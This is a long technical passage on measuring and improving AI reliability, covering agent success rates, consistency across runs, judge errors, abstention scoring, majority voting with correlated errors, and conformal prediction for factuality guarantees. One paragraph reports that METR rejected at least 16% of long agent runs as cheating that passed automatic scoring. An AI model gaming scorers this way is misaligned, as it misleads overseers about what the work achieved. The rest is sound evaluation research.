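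Success rates in actual work are lower still. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on figures OpenAI released in November, says the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have delegated different tasks as the models improved, which would change the operational profile along with the success rate.

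Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous and impossible tasks. He calculates that METR's trend would predict tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and an expert may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a gap of about three times. The size of that remaining gap is uncertain, because METR hadn't measured the newest models and Naam infers their time horizons from a general capability index.

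Tasks that need judgement seem to be especially hard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for one of the update's tasks, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee's work, not even the two that lead its capability index.

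### The same request several times

An average success rate of 50% can describe very different systems. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could learn to rely on such a system for the first group of tasks, but could never rely on one that had a 50% chance on every task.

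Two measures separate these cases. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the stricter pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If pₜ is the probability of success on task t, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ over all tasks, and pass^k is the average of pₜᵏ. The table compares a system like GPT-5, with a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed third, to one that has a 50% chance on every task.

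| System | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on a third, never on a third, half the time on a third | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |

The second system is better for ideas if someone can recognise the good ones, while the first is better for answers if the user knows which tasks it handles.

Companies have begun to publish such figures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly in all five attempts on AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. Its average success rate in single attempts must then be between 62.5% and about 91%. The rate is 62.5% if the model either always succeeds or always fails on each question, and about 91% if every question is equally difficult for it.

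As part of a broader study of agents, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times. Where they could, they turned off random sampling of tokens, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. Reasoning models don't offer this setting.

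The researchers score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the measure is deliberately separate from accuracy. Consistency remained low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

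The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, the score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Newer models' stated confidence was better calibrated and they broke fewer rules, but on GAIA they became no better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

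Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures and weights is subjective, and that they used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each. Averaging the measures differently could show faster or slower progress. But the low consistency doesn't depend on the weights, and it matters most when an agent acts without supervision. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

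### Wrong benchmark answers and unreliable judges

Benchmarks can contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was considerably higher on the 26 tasks, and the models also appeared better calibrated, since the faulty answer key had made some justified confidence look like overconfidence. If 2% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, its raw scores can't support a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand.

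Judges make mistakes on new answers too. Human experts disagree, and a language model acting as judge may prefer longer answers or its own. Let p be the true failure rate, f the judge's false acceptance rate and a the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. The judge then reports failures at a rate of

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a.

With p = 1%, f = 20% and a = 2%, the reported rate is about 2.8%, nearly three times the true one. A tester who knows f and a can solve the equation for p. But if a is really 2.5% and she believes it is 2%, she will calculate a failure rate of 1.6% instead of 1%. She therefore needs enough expert-checked cases to estimate the judge's errors, and her final bound has to include the uncertainty in that estimate. Agreement between several judges isn't enough, because they may share a bias.

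A test can report no failures even though some occurred. If the judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 results with no reported failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of two in a thousand, instead of the one in a thousand that a perfect judge would support.

Automatic scoring programs have a different weakness, in that a model may pass them without doing the task. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and rejected at least 16% of them as illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

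### Rewording and silent updates

People phrase the same request in many ways, and a tester who writes one tidy version of each request may miss most of the failures. Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of clearly worded refund requests and 20% of confusingly worded ones, and a tenth of refund requests are confusingly worded. Its overall failure rate on refund requests is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. Zhao therefore recommends estimating how often users choose each wording, as well as how often they make each request. Generated paraphrases aren't enough, because they may change the meaning of the request or be unlike anything customers write.

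Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to a prompt's formatting altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models are less fragile, but Rabanser and colleagues still found considerable differences between them when they tried five paraphrases of each task. Most of the models handled simulated software faults better than reworded instructions.

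A reliability claim also applies only to the version tested. Providers can change a model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing the product's name, and Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences in ChatGPT's behaviour between versions only months apart. An update may well improve the system, but the old tests can't show that. Even if the software stays the same, a change in who uses it can invalidate the claim, and statistical guarantees that rely on calibration data have the same problem.

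Zhao suggests light monitoring between full acceptance tests, with a list of changes that require a new test. Monitoring can detect a large deterioration quickly but may miss a small one. If an update raises the failure rate tenfold, from one in ten thousand requests to one in a thousand, a check of 200 independent requests has an 82% chance of finding no failures.

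## Sampling again, voting and declining to answer

An operator whose tests show too many failures, and who has no outside checker, can still get more reliable answers from the model alone. The model can decline questions it is likely to get wrong, answer the same question several times so that the operator can take the majority answer, or judge answers that it or another model has written. These methods add no new facts, so they help only if wrong answers differ from right ones in a way the operator can detect, such as lower confidence or less agreement between runs.

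### When to answer

Like a person acting on an unchecked output, a model should answer only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns nothing, then p, the probability of being right, must exceed L(1 − p). This rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L).

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer at 60% confidence loses 0.6 points on average (0.6 − 3 × 0.4), while one at 80% confidence gains 0.2. An examiner can create the same incentive without penalties by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for "I don't know".

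The right value of L depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit. A model with one fixed threshold will therefore decline to answer too often for some users and give too many wrong answers for others.

The rule also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer when L = 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

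### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmarks count only correct answers, which amounts to setting L = 0. The threshold is then zero, and a guess can never score worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's scoring instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

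The penalty for wrong answers can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a program that declined every question would score higher than either.

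GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it often declined to answer. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which the examiner explains in the question itself how errors and abstentions will be scored. In February 2026 they tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The penalties for an error were 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

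They also tested a simple consistency check. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". With a penalty of 0, declining is pointless, so the model instead picks the better of its two answers.

The researchers first ran the questions without any rubric. They report average scores for penalties of 0 and 1, and the difference between the two is the error rate. The table's figures for what each model did are calculated from these scores and are accurate to within about a percentage point.

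| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined many questions. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, which gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason not to use it. The check was far from a guarantee, since 13% of the answers that passed were still wrong for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of these errors probably passed because the model had made the same mistake twice.

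Stating the penalty helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised these scores to 0.30 and 0.26. Under open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, so the scoring no longer discouraged using it.

With one exception, the models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not by enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though its instructions were to answer only above that level.

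The researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the four models. Their developers have also released newer models since. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. An operator who knows how much harm an error would do can put the threshold in the model's standing instructions, but should then test whether the model follows it.

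### Measuring confidence

A confidence estimate should be calibrated and, separately, should discriminate between right and wrong answers. Researchers often measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), for which they group answers by confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. They usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

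If a model is right 70% of the time, a program that attaches "70%" to every answer has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways of estimating confidence. The researchers collected 347,496 answers, with the written reasoning, from six openly available reasoning models, on questions about medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general knowledge. Some estimators used the text of the reasoning, while others used the numbers inside the network. The researchers trained the estimators on one group of question sets and tested them on another, which resembles using them on new work.

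The best AUROC was 0.672, so when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one received the higher confidence about a third of the time. The best ECE was 0.148, an average gap of about 15 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A different method achieved each result, and more complex estimators did not reliably beat simple ones. The six models had between 4 and 33 billion parameters, and the researchers cut off their output at 4,096 tokens, so leading models may do better. The study left out repeated sampling, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for long reasoning.

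Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested repeated sampling on 16 models. They compared it with asking the model how confident it is, with rewording the question, and with their own method of putting a harmless sentence before the question. For example, before asking which EP a singer released in 2019, they remarked that artists may release an EP in any year of their career. An answer that changes after such a remark is suspect. The table gives the average AUROC of each method.

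| Test | Model states its confidence | Repeated question | Reworded question | Harmless sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| Simple arithmetic problems | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| School statistics | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Long factual texts | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Program code | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (corrected version) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

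The models' stated confidence was barely better than chance on any test. Agreement between repeated answers was much more informative, except on the statistics questions. But agreement overstated the chance of being right, with an ECE of 0.393 on SimpleQA compared with 0.166 for the added sentence. Wu and colleagues drew 30 answers to each version of a question, so their method takes a lot of computation. They tested slower reasoning models only on the statistics questions.

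Another approach, described in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026), is to fine-tune a small model several times with different settings and compare the probabilities that the versions give to each answer. The system returns a single answer only if the lowest probability any version gives it is higher than the highest probability any version gives an alternative. If the versions give answer A between 50% and 80% and answer B between 10% and 40%, the system returns A. If one more version gives B 55%, the system returns both A and B.

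On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to one answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the accompanying text, it committed less often, but still on 65–71% of questions, down from 87–92%. All the versions share one underlying model and the same training data, and the method can't detect an error they all make.

Even with a poor confidence score, an operator can get a proven limit on errors by using conformal prediction to set the threshold for answering. The system then has to decline more often than it would with a better score.

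### Taking the majority

If three answers are each right with probability 90% and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%.

If the three answers are always right or wrong together, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single answer. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the general result that when voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

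A model's average accuracy is not enough to show that its repeated answers meet these conditions. Runs on a fixed question are independent because each draws its tokens afresh. But a model with 90% average accuracy may always be right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the rest, and voting never improves such a model.

With enough runs, a vote returns the answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore helps when the model's errors are scattered. If the right year has a probability of 0.4 and no wrong year has more than 0.1, a vote among a thousand answers will almost certainly be right. But if the errors coincide, so that a single wrong year is more probable than the right one, voting does harm because it picks that wrong year, as always taking the most probable token would.

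A model's answers may also vary too little for repeated sampling to help. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which models emulated the votes of individual people. For more than 99% of those people, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs. Using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served group of voters.

Researchers often summarise shared errors by their average correlation ρ. N votes are then equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. The same formula applies to related test cases. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which covers a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts with ρ = 0.3, which are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. More attempts add little, because the formula cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority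 Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) includes the underlying proof. If each vote is right with probability p, the variance of the share of right votes approaches p(1 − p)ρ as N grows, whereas it would approach zero if the votes were independent.

Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards from the goal, did not help in the mathematics competition. Switching to a more capable model made a much larger difference than any such change in the voting.

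### Repetition with a judging model

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) prove that, for a fixed input with a definite right answer, repeating the prompt and using a model to judge the answers can make errors as rare as desired. If each run has a 33% chance of being right, ten independent runs are all wrong only 1.8% of the time.

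Someone still has to find the right answer among the ten, and Rautenberg and Schippkus give this job to a second model. Let s be the share of right answers that the judging model accepts and f its false acceptance rate. It then judges each accepted answer K more times, and the system keeps those that a majority of the K verdicts support. If the majority accepts right answers at a rate S and wrong ones at a rate F, the probability that the answer the system finally selects is wrong is

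(1 − p)fF / (psS + (1 − p)fF).

If the verdicts are independent and f is below one half, F is at most exp(−2K(½ − f)²), so it falls exponentially as K grows. With p = 33%, s = 75% and f = 25%, a single verdict leaves 40% of accepted answers wrong. Another 17 verdicts reduce this to 0.8%. The number of runs doesn't appear in the formula. Extra runs make it more likely that some answer passes, but not that a passing answer is correct.

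The weak point is the assumption that the verdicts are independent. Suppose the judging model always accepts a quarter of the wrong answers, because they look plausible, and always rejects the rest. Its false acceptance rate is still 25%, but the 17 further verdicts on each wrong answer all repeat the first. If the model also gives the same verdict every time on each right answer, 40% of the accepted answers remain wrong, however often it votes.

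The experiment in the paper can't show which case is closer to reality. Rautenberg and Schippkus gave a small model simple tasks, such as finding the seventh word of a sentence. In place of a real judging model, they used a program that took the true verdict and reversed it at random a quarter of the time. This made the errors independent by construction, so the results necessarily matched the formulas exactly. Rautenberg and Schippkus conclude that the independence assumption is appropriate for simple tasks, but they assumed it for the judging model rather than testing it.

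### Different models, the same mistakes

Models from different companies are not fully independent either, because they choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In the other collection, which covered 349 models and mostly had questions with nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

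Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different makers and designs. Faulty tests may explain part of this, because when the official answer is wrong, all good models will make the same "mistake". They are unlikely to explain everything, since nearly every pair of models, including weak ones, agreed more than chance would predict.

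*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this affects voting. On questions about Colombian law, the majority among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model from the same results and the vote included weaker models. Even so, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so voting sometimes missed a correct answer that a model had given.

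Panels of judging models have the same problem. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. This is roughly what one would expect, because two equally good votes, with ties broken at random, are right no more often than one.

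In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Among the most capable judges, the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, no number of such judges is worth more than 1.8 independent ones. Variety helped somewhat, as panels mixing leading and openly available models were the most accurate of the combinations in the study.

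A judge can also share errors with the model it judges. Suppose the judge also gets half of the other model's missed questions wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. If it accepts any answer that matches its own, its false acceptance rate is 30%. If the two models chose among three wrong options at random, the rate would be about 17%. Kim and colleagues found that judging models consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. An operator should therefore measure a judging model's error rates separately for each model it judges.

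### A million steps without an error

In some tasks, voting works extremely well. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about 1,050 errors.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error. Model calls vote on each move, and in one variant the first move to receive three votes wins. If each vote is right with probability 99.9% and votes on the same move are independent, a wrong move wins with probability about 10 × 0.001³, or one in a hundred million. The chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is then about 99%.

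The first three rounds of votes took nearly all the model calls, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after that. A few moves needed noticeably more rounds than the rest, which suggests that errors on the same move were correlated. To reduce this problem, the system discards suspicious responses before counting votes, a step called red-flagging.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. It divides into tiny steps, and the system votes after every move, so it can outvote an error before later moves build on it. A simple rule determines the correct move from the current position and the previous move, and each move is short enough for a program to tell whether two votes are the same. A legal argument or a research project may have several good next steps, and two votes for the same step may use different words.

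Voting on each step also requires the right move to be the model's most common choice at each of the million steps. Suppose that in a single position the model chose one particular wrong move 60% of the time. If the first move to get three votes won, the system would make that wrong move 68% of the time, which is worse than a single call.

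## Error limits from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to choose the cutoff for a confidence score. This gives a proven limit on errors even if the score is badly calibrated. The guarantee is about coverage, the share of cases in which a promised property holds. For a multiple-choice question, the property might be that the right option is among those the system returns.

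### Setting the threshold

The operator collects n past cases with known answers, called calibration cases, and chooses α, the error rate she can tolerate. She gives each case a score, which is higher the worse the model did. For multiple-choice questions, a common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. She sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as her threshold the one at position

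⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a new question, the system scores every option as if it were the right one and returns those that score no higher than the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For example, if the model gives four options probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%, the system returns the first two.

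The returned set contains the right option with a probability of at least 1 − α. If no two scores tie, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so for 99 cases coverage lies between 90% and 91%. (Here it is exactly 90%, because the position needed no rounding.)

### Why the limit holds for any model

The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new case in among the calibration cases would not change their joint distribution. If we rank the new case's score together with the 99 calibration scores, it is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The new score is no higher than the 90th-lowest calibration score exactly when it is among the lowest 90 of the 100, which has probability 90/100.

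This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its probabilities are calibrated. A model that assigned probabilities to four options at random would also reach 90% coverage, but the system would return 3.6 of the four options on average. A better model reaches the same coverage with smaller sets.

The operator has to fix the scoring method before she looks at the calibration cases, and she can't clean up those cases afterwards. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) points out that removing the cases the model got wrong would break exchangeability, since nobody can remove such cases from future use. A 99.9% target also requires at least 999 calibration cases. With only 99, the threshold would have to be the 100th score in a list of 99, so no finite threshold would work.

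Coverage of 90% is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, and her own set may be unrepresentative. With 99 independent cases, the true coverage of her threshold typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and about one time in twenty it is below 85%. With 999 cases, the typical difference is about 1 point. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) describes a version that aims for coverage slightly above the target. Under some further assumptions, her own threshold then meets the target with a confidence she chooses. The extra margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration cases.

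### Splitting an answer into claims

Free text has no short list of options to choose from, so one solution is to have the model generate a list. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024) calibrate a rule for when to stop sampling answers, so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer at the promised rate. They tested this on tasks including writing radiology reports. But a doctor who receives several reports, at least one of which is probably acceptable, still has to work out which ones are.

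The method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) returns a single text instead. It relies on the fact that a vaguer statement is easier to get right. For example, Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, but the answer "in Kentucky" would be true if he had been born anywhere in the state. Every statement corresponds to a set of more specific statements that imply it, and the statement is correct if the set contains the truth. A guarantee that the set contains the truth is therefore a guarantee that the text is correct.

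The system makes an answer vaguer by splitting it into separate claims, giving each a confidence score and deleting the least certain ones. The table shows an invented calibration case, an answer about a bridge.

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 | 0.95 | Yes |
| It carries a railway | 0.80 | Yes |
| It is 640 metres long | 0.70 | No |
| Its engineer came from Leeds | 0.60 | Yes |
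| It closed for repairs in 1975 | 0.30 | No |

This answer's calibration score is 0.70, the highest confidence of any false claim in it, because deleting every claim with a confidence of 0.70 or less leaves only true ones. An answer with no false claims scores 0. The operator scores 99 answers this way and takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.85. The system then deletes every claim in new answers with a confidence of 0.85 or less. By the same ranking argument, at least 90% of new answers contain no false claims after filtering.

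If the answer in the table were a new one, the system would keep only the opening date. It would delete both false claims, but also the true ones about the railway and the engineer.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with three datasets. Filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on FActScore (biographies), from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions (general knowledge), and from 75% to 95% on MATH (mathematics problems). They report that filtering kept most of the claims.

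### How much of the text survives

Filters in later studies kept a much smaller share of the claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied the same kind of filter to answers to medical questions, with a target of 90%. It kept 24% of the claims on average. In one example, it removed nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's four-sentence explanation of how often people need a shingles vaccine.

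Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found similar losses at a target of only 80%. With the small model Mistral 7B, the standard filter deleted 82% of the correct claims and left about four claims per answer. The answers' length, roughly 25 claims each, is probably one reason, because the guarantee requires every remaining claim to be true, and that becomes less likely with each additional claim.

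Another reason is that the confidence scores are poor. When a model makes some errors with high confidence, those errors raise the threshold for every answer, and true claims with moderate confidence are removed. Cherian and colleagues therefore trained a combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible at the same target. This raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

Mathematical reasoning is harder to filter because later steps depend on earlier ones. In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, the step "p² is even" makes no sense if the filter has deleted "p² = 2q²". Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore recorded which claims each claim depends on and deleted any claim that had lost its support. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report that this method removes up to 60% of true claims at strict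 targets when it uses hand-made scores. They trained a score on up to 30 features of each claim, such as how often it recurs when the model answers again and how many other claims connect to it.

In one problem from MATH, all 12 claims of the solution were correct, but filtering with the hand-made score kept none of them, while filtering with the trained score kept nine. The solution used an uncommon technique, so its key steps rarely appeared in other samples, and the hand-made score, which is based on agreement between samples, gave them low values. Over all the MATH problems, with a 97% coverage target, the trained score kept an average of 1.76 claims per solution, compared with 0.73 for the hand-made score, and coverage was within half a percentage point of the target.

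GPT-5-mini solved 81% of the problems without any error, in solutions that averaged 7.3 claims. Raising that share to 97% meant deleting about three-quarters of the text, even with the better score's 141% gain. The gains were smaller and less regular on FELM, a dataset with shorter chains of reasoning, where the hand-made score kept more claims at some targets. The table compares the shares of claims kept in these studies.

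| Study | Text | Target | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4 on three datasets | 80–95% | More than half |
| Cherian and colleagues, standard score | Medical answers | 90% | 24% |
| Cherian and colleagues, trained score | Medical answers | 90% | 39% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues, standard method | Mistral 7B on eight topics | 80% | 16% |
| Hittesdorf and colleagues, hand-made score | GPT-5-mini on MATH | 97% | 10% |
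| Hittesdorf and colleagues, trained score | GPT-5-mini on MATH | 97% | 24% |

Cherian and colleagues also offer the reverse approach, in which the system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports how likely the result is to be free of errors. It kept almost the whole shingles answer and gave a 63% probability that what it kept was error-free. Across the medical questions, these probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%, and in tests they closely matched how often the answers were error-free.

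This is more informative than an almost empty answer with a 90% guarantee, but it may not be reliable enough to act on. At 63%, relying on the whole text is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is less than about 1.7 times the benefit of a correct answer.

### Promises kept by saying nothing

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. The proof depends on this because the system must always have a safe option. At targets of 98% and 99% on MATH, Hittesdorf and colleagues' system deleted every claim in every solution. They attribute this to having too few calibration cases with errors.

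Empty answers count as correct, so they can also hide a high error rate in the others. Suppose a system returns nothing for 40% of questions, a correct answer for 50% and an answer with a false claim for 10%. It has met a 90% target, yet one in six of its non-empty answers contains an error. In the worst case, a system could meet the target by returning nothing for 90% of questions and a false answer for the other 10%. An operator who reports coverage should also report how often the system returns nothing, how many claims it keeps and how often its non-empty answers are wrong.

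### This patient and this contract

Even if no answer is empty, a patient can't conclude that the answer she gets has a 90% chance of being correct, because the guarantee is an average over all the questions people ask, and the system may do worse on questions like hers.

Rubashevskii and colleagues measured such differences in 300 answers on each of eight topics, using a single threshold and a target of 80%. For the model Gemma-3 12B, average coverage was close to the target, but it was 88% for films, 74% for events and 65% for artworks. An answer about an artwork was almost three times as likely to contain a false claim as one about a film.

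The simplest fix is to set a separate threshold for each topic. The average deviation from the target then fell from 6.45 to 0.50 percentage points, but the operator has to know each question's topic and have enough labelled cases for each topic.

Rubashevskii and colleagues' own method doesn't need the topics. It uses part of the labelled data to train a small network that predicts, from the wording of a question, how strict the threshold should be. The system divides each claim's score by this prediction, and the operator then uses other labelled cases to set one threshold for the adjusted scores. Because the network is fixed before the threshold is set, the ranking argument still applies, and the overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly. The method spread the errors more evenly, reducing the average deviation to 0.85 points, but results varied more between random splits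 of the data, and the filter still deleted about 81% of the correct claims.

Ye and colleagues cite proofs that no repair can guarantee exact coverage for every possible input from a finite sample without further assumptions. Any given patient differs in some respect from everyone in the calibration data. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar results, the only way to be sure of covering that patient's case is to return every possible answer or, when filtering claims, to delete them all.

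A more modest goal is a guarantee for groups of similar questions. Ye and colleagues varied the threshold with each question's estimated difficulty. They tested this on school mathematics problems with the small model Llama 3 8B, which answered each problem five times. The system returned a set of these answers for each problem, and the target was for 95% of the sets to contain a correct answer. With a single threshold, 79.9% of the sets did so in the worst of five difficulty groups, and the sets contained 4.7 of the five answers on average. With the variable threshold, the worst group's share rose to 88.5% and the average set shrank to 2.4 answers.

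That is still well short of 95% for the hardest problems. A much simpler rule, returning only the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, did almost as well. It was correct 96.4% of the time overall and 86.5% in the worst group.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the version with the smallest sets had 76.2% coverage, below its 80% target. This is probably because it removes some answers after applying the threshold, while the theorem applies only to the full set. Without that step, and with an extra safety margin, the method reached 80.1% coverage overall and 76.3% in the worse of two groups. A single threshold gave slightly smaller sets but only 65.1% coverage in that group.

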